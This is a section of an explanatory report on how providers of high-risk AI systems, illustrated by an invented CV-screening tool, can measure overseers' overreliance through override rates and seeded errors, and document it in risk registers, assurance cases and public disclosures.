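### What live monitoring can reveal

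Once a system is in use, the easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of all outputs that overseers reject. It combines three things:

override rate = error rate × (1 − overreliance rate) + (1 − error rate) × underreliance rate

For the lender this is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 8.5%. Very different situations produce the same figure:

| Model's error rate | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Override rate | Errors accepted per 10,000 outputs |
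| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 25% | 5% | 8.5% | 125 |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 8.5% | 600 |
| 20% | 77.5% | 5% | 8.5% | 1,550 |

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. A high rate can also be a bad sign. The EDPS says a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly has design faults and should not go into production until its developers have dealt with the risks. A target for overrides would make matters worse, because officers could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

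An average override rate can also hide groups of cases that nobody checks. In its work on automated recruitment, the ICO describes managers who weigh up the responses of successful candidates but simply click to reject those with a "red" score. Their override rate could look healthy across all candidates but be zero for those the system rejects. The lender should therefore calculate the rate separately for recommended approvals and refusals, and for each score band.

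To estimate overreliance from live use, the lender has to find out which recommendations were wrong. The EDPS suggests examining a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. In a year the lender's officers accept 9,150 recommendations and override 850. Suppose experienced reviewers decide a random 915 of the accepted cases again, without seeing the recommendations, and conclude that 60 of the recommendations were wrong. That implies officers accepted about 600 wrong recommendations over the year. If the reviewers also examine the 850 overrides and find 400 justified, then officers accepted about 600 of 1,000 wrong recommendations, an overreliance rate of 60%.

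This estimate will be too low if the reviewers miss the same errors as the officers. It also covers only mistakes that a careful person can find in the file, not those that appear when a borrower defaults. Logging the reason for each override, as the ICO recommends, helps reviewers judge whether the override was justified and developers find repeated faults.

Monitoring is better at detecting changes in overreliance than at measuring its exact rate. If the lender seeds 40 comparable errors every month and the true overreliance rate stays at 60%, most monthly results will fall between about 45% and 75% by chance. A single month at 70% could therefore easily be chance, but several months in a row near 70% would be a reason to investigate, especially if officers were also spending less time on each file.

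Several measures together can narrow down why overrides fall. If officers still catch as many seeded errors and reviewers find fewer wrong recommendations, the model has probably improved. If officers miss more seeded errors, they are probably checking less. If their unaided decisions, which the EDPS also recommends testing, get worse too, they may be losing skill.

Updating the model can make earlier results obsolete, because the new version may make different mistakes. The EDPS expects institutions to reassess their oversight procedures whenever the system changes. The lender therefore needs to replace the old seeds with new examples of wrong recommendations, since officers could otherwise keep scoring well by spotting errors the model no longer makes.

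## How should the mitigation and its limits be documented?

A provider that has measured overreliance must also report what it found. The people who accept the residual risk, buy the system, check its outputs and inspect it for the authorities mostly read different documents, and a finding's limits can be left out between one document and the next. Suppose a test shows that explanations helped recruiters at three employers catch somewhat more of a system's mistakes. The risk manager records this as "explanations reduce overreliance". The technical writer states in the instructions that explanations "enable recruiters to detect errors", and the sales team calls the product "explainable and safe". The buyer then has no way of knowing that recruiters in the test missed nearly half of the mistakes.

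The recruitment system in this example is invented. It uses another company's language model to read CVs and recommends to a recruiter whether to interview or reject each applicant. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act.

### Five documents and their readers

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with staff at a bank to turn the Act's requirements for such systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). The questions cover Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. The provider's developers answer with evidence, such as test results. Punzi and colleagues have not yet studied whether the questions help companies comply.

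| Document | Main readers | What it should contain about explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk register | The provider's risk managers and whoever accepts the risk | The hazard, the measured effect of the explanations, the remaining harm and the decision to accept it |
| Technical documentation | Authorities | How the provider tested the explanations, with full results |
| Instructions for use | The deployer and its overseers | Which errors the explanations can reveal, how often overseers missed errors, and the working conditions in the test |
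| Model or system card | Buyers, researchers and companies that build on the model | A summary of the results and a list of untested uses |
| Monitoring plan | The provider's and deployer's monitoring staff, and authorities | What to measure, how often, who does it and which results require action |

The AI Act requires a documented risk management system but does not prescribe a register. Punzi and colleagues ask how the provider defines acceptable residual risk, how it measures that risk, and why it considers what remains of each hazard acceptable. A register would need to answer these questions, so recording the residual risk only as "low" would not be enough.

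The second of Annex IV's nine items includes an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs, among them the technical measures that help deployers interpret its output. It also requires test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Later items cover the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the system after sale, so the register and the monitoring plan belong in the same file.

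Read literally, the item on oversight is about which measures the system needs, so a provider could answer by describing its explanation panel and arguing that it is suitable. Punzi and colleagues also ask what measures against overreliance are in place and "what evidence shows they work", and suggest comparing versions of the interface or running usability studies. They also ask for tests or drills showing that overseers can detect anomalies and override the system. For a provider that relies on explanations, these are probably the most important of the toolkit's 488 questions, but they are easy to overlook among so many.

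Punzi and colleagues ask whether the provider describes in the instructions how it checked that its explanations are faithful, and what it tells recruiters there about candidates with nearly identical scores. If one applicant scores 81.2 and another 81.1, the difference may be noise, but a language model asked to explain the ranking will readily give a reason. The provider should tell recruiters in the instructions to ignore such differences. It would be safer still if the system did not explain them.

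The provider in this example also depends on documentation from the company that supplies its language model. That company must give detailed documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but it only has to give a shorter, high-level version to businesses that build on its model. Punzi and colleagues argue that this leaves the recruitment provider legally responsible for a system it cannot fully examine. The two companies can agree on fuller access by contract. The Act encourages the AI Office to draft voluntary terms for such contracts, but the Office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. Without access to the model's internals, the provider can still use counterfactual prompting, such as removing a detail from a CV to see whether the output changes.

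The monitoring plan has a similar problem. The provider needs to know how often recruiters accept wrong recommendations, but the recruiters work for its customers. The provider cannot test them by inserting known errors into an employer's queue without the employer's permission, so the plan and the sales contract must specify who runs these tests and who sees the results.

### A risk-register entry in two versions

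A weak entry for the recruitment system might look like this:

| Risk | Mitigation | Residual risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters may over-rely on recommendations | The system explains every recommendation | Low |

Nobody could show that this entry is wrong, because it contains no result to check. It doesn't even identify who would suffer the harm. A strong entry takes more space:

| Field | Entry |
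| --- | --- |
| Hazard | The system recommends rejecting a qualified applicant, usually because it has misread the CV. This happens to 400 of every 10,000 applicants. |
| Harm | The applicant loses an interview. |
| Recipient of the explanation | The recruiter, who reviews every recommended rejection. |
| Explanation method | The language model writes two sentences naming the missing requirement, with a link to the relevant part of the CV. |
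| Faithfulness test | Testers added the "missing" requirement to the CV in plain words and ran the system again. The recommendation changed to "interview" for 141 of 150 correct rejections and 31 of 50 wrong ones. |
| User test | Sixty recruiters from three employers each judged 40 old applications, including 10 wrong rejections. Half of the recruiters saw explanations. |
| Overreliance rate | 45% with explanations (135 of 300) and 58% without (174 of 300). The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 3 to 23 percentage points. |
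| Underreliance rate | 7% with explanations and 6% without. |
| Remaining harm | About 180 qualified applicants in every 10,000 lose an interview (plausible range 150 to 210). A third of them have foreign qualifications, compared with an eighth of all applicants. |
| Not tested | CVs in languages other than English and German; recruiters who handle more than 150 applications a day. |
| Accepted by | The provider's head of risk, on 14 October 2026. |
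| Reason | The remaining harm is below the limit of 200 that the provider set before the test. Engineers must correct how the system reads foreign qualifications by 31 January 2027. |
| Reopen the decision if | The supplier changes the language model; overreliance exceeds 50% in two monthly tests in a row; an employer uses the system outside the tested conditions; or the engineers miss the January deadline. |

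The faithfulness test reports right and wrong rejections separately because a combined pass rate can mask failures on wrong rejections, where the recruiter needs the explanation most. The explanations passed in 172 of 200 cases overall (86%), but in only 62% of wrong rejections. In the other 19 wrong rejections, something besides the named requirement was keeping the applicant out, and a recruiter who checked the linked part of the CV would not have found it.

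The entry also shows that the benefit is modest. Without explanations, recruiters would let through about 232 wrong rejections per 10,000 applicants. With explanations, about 52 of those applicants would get an interview, though the true figure could be as low as a dozen or as high as 90.

A strong entry can record a poor decision, but it gives readers the information they need to challenge it. Here, they could object to the head of risk's decision because the plausible range for the remaining harm extends above the limit of 200, and a stricter manager would have asked for a larger test. A more serious objection is that the harm is unevenly distributed. The entry's figures imply that an applicant with foreign qualifications is about three and a half times as likely as other applicants to be qualified and lose an interview through this fault. An average below the limit doesn't make that acceptable,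 and the provider should arguably withhold recommendations for these applicants until its engineers have fixed the fault.

The threshold for reopening the decision follows from the limit. At an overreliance rate of 50%, recruiters would let 200 of the 400 wrong rejections stand. If the provider had picked a threshold without working out the harm, overreliance might have risen well past the point at which it had agreed to act.

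### From an entry to an argument

The register records what the provider found. An assurance case also explains why those findings support the provider's claim. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author breaks the main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and looks for defeaters, reasons a claim might be false despite its evidence.

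Researchers at the University of York have applied this method to explanations. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a template for arguing that a model is "sufficiently interpretable" in a particular context. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), which discusses the template, says the first step is to ask why the project needs interpretability. Ward gives two answers in *Interpretability requirements*. A project may need to explain accidents after they happen, for legal reasons, or it may be unable to tolerate any accident and so need to predict how the model will behave.

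Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on its purpose. A link to an applicant's degree certificate may be enough to catch a mistake, but an explanation for rejected applicants has to give the real reason for the decision.

For the recruitment system, the main claim could be that explanations reduce the share of wrong rejections that recruiters accept, under the conditions in the test. It depends on three smaller claims:

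| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The explanations are faithful: they name the requirement that led to the rejection. | The test in which testers edited the CVs | The named requirement did not account for 19 of the 50 wrong rejections. |
| Recruiters understand them: they know what to check. | When asked to check a rationale, 24 of 30 recruiters opened the right part of the CV. | The testers had told them to check. At work they may not. |
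| Recruiters act on them: they overrule the system when they find a mistake. | Recruiters with explanations accepted 45% of wrong rejections, compared with 58% without. | The test allowed three minutes per application, but some employers allow one. |

The provider has to address each defeater or narrow its claim. For example, it could repeat the user test with a one-minute limit, or state in the instructions that the results apply only to recruiters who have three minutes. The first defeater is true, so the provider can't claim that the explanations are faithful in general.

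Arguing for all three claims is useful even though the user test has already measured the result, because that test covers only one version of the system and one group of recruiters. The three claims help the provider work out which later changes would undermine the result. If the supplier releases a new language model, the provider must test faithfulness again, but recruiters probably still know how to find a degree on a CV. If an employer doubles its recruiters' quota, the explanations are as faithful as before, but recruiters may stop acting on them. *E-LENS* (2025) makes the general point that developers need to keep updating an assurance case for machine learning as the data and the system's performance change.

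The user test is still necessary. Recruiters might understand faithful explanations and act on them, yet catch only mistakes they would have noticed anyway. The first two rows of the table don't rule that out.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) similarly find, in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, that explanation methods are valuable in arguing that a system is safe but are not sufficient on their own. In the recruitment example, even a perfect argument about explanations would not settle whether 400 wrong rejections per 10,000 applicants is too many.

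The method has a weakness, because the provider writes the argument and also chooses the objections to it (the defeaters). A provider who wants to sell the system can choose defeaters that are easy to answer. Some defeaters should therefore come from someone who does not benefit from the sale, ideally a recruiter who has used the system under normal workloads.

### What the largest companies disclose

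Outsiders rarely see a company's risk register, so Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied which AI risks companies acknowledge in public in *Unmitigated?*. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification. The researchers also invited the companies to submit corrections, and 16 replied.

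Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and only six acknowledged "overreliance and unsafe use". For the largest 1,000, the estimate for that category is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 5.5%. These figures may overstate how many companies had wrong outputs in mind, because the category also includes emotional dependence on AI.

Of the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and 19 acknowledged that people may be unable to understand or explain an AI system's decisions. Explanations are supposed to solve this second problem, and about three times as many companies mentioned it as mentioned overreliance, which explanations can make worse.

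The researchers also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one mitigation. They had planned to link each mitigation to the risk it addressed, but dropped this because the companies rarely gave enough detail. A reader who learns that a company explains its AI system's decisions usually can't tell which harm the explanations are meant to prevent, or whether they prevent it.

A company that doesn't mention a risk publicly may still address it internally. The sample also left out companies that were not listed at the time, including OpenAI and Anthropic. But existing reporting schemes provide little of the missing information. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international framework, published a second version of its questionnaire in May 2026. According to Saeri and colleagues, it still has no question about which mitigation addresses which risk.

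### How experts rate overreliance

Companies may leave overreliance out because it seems minor beside other AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, gives some support for that view. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed the same 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. After three rounds, overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th by expected severity over the next five years, but eighth when the experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most.

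Experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, which included overreliance for 111 of the 272. When naming their top concerns, everyone could choose from all the risks. The researchers suggest that the experts may have found risks outside their own field more striking, or cared about harms that the severity scale did not capture well.

The scale may explain part of the low ranking. It had to cover harms from minor injuries to more than a million deaths, and it placed "clear to systemic discrimination" on the second of five levels, labelled "minor". A few hundred people wrongly losing interviews would rank near the bottom of such a scale. The ranking may help a government decide which global risks to tackle first, but it does not justify a recruitment provider leaving overreliance out of its risk register. The same experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance.

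### Formality and blame

A provider could answer all 488 questions without helping recruiters catch any more mistakes. It would assess its own recruitment system before selling it, so perhaps nobody outside the company would read the answers until something went wrong. The company study cites research on environmental and social reporting, which found that some companies used disclosure strategically instead of changing what they did.

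Reporting can change behaviour, though. According to the same study, after the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to comparable companies elsewhere in Europe. Investors can compare emissions from year to year, which a statement like "explanations are provided" doesn't allow. The example therefore supports publishing overreliance rates, with the counts used to calculate them, more than it supports publishing longer descriptions of explanation methods.

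A second objection is that these documents can make the overseer responsible for failures she could not prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the overseer absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make flawed systems seem acceptable while shifting accountability to people who cannot do what the policy expects of them.

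Explanations can make it easier to blame the user for an AI system's mistake. Suppose a recruiter accepts its wrong recommendation to reject an applicant, and the applicant complains. The instructions for use require recruiters to "review each explanation and exercise independent judgement", and the logs show the explanation was on her screen for 50 seconds. Her employer concludes she was careless, and the provider says it gave her everything she needed.

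A strong register entry makes it harder to defend the conclusion that the recruiter was careless. In the provider's own test, recruiters with explanations and three minutes per file accepted 45% of the system's wrong rejections. Accepting another wrong rejection is roughly what the provider predicted, so it is poor evidence of carelessness on its own. The entry also names the person who accepted this level of failure before the recruiter used the system.

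The recruiter benefits only if the relevant findings reach her employer and, if there is a dispute, her. The instructions for use should therefore state the overreliance rate and the workload at which the provider measured it. An instruction not to exceed 150 applications a day assigns responsibility to the employer, which sets the quota, whereas an instruction to "exercise independent judgement" assigns it to a recruiter who may not have time to do so. Before including any instruction, the provider can check whether whoever it addresses can follow it.

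Experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues assigned the most responsibility for AI risks in general to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that employers and other deployers have incentives not to use existing methods of reducing overreliance, and will be responsible if they fail to use them. The researchers also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share responsibility and none acts on it. Naming one person responsible for each decision in the register partly guards against this.

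Honest records can hurt the provider. A figure of 45% looks bad beside a competitor's "low", and a lawyer for a rejected applicant could use it to show that the provider knew about the problem. Some companies may therefore prefer not to measure, which is risky given the AI Act's rules on foreseeable misuse. Employers can change this incentive sooner than regulators can, by asking every supplier how many wrong recommendations its test included and how many of those recruiters accepted. These questions put a supplier that wrote "low" at a disadvantage.
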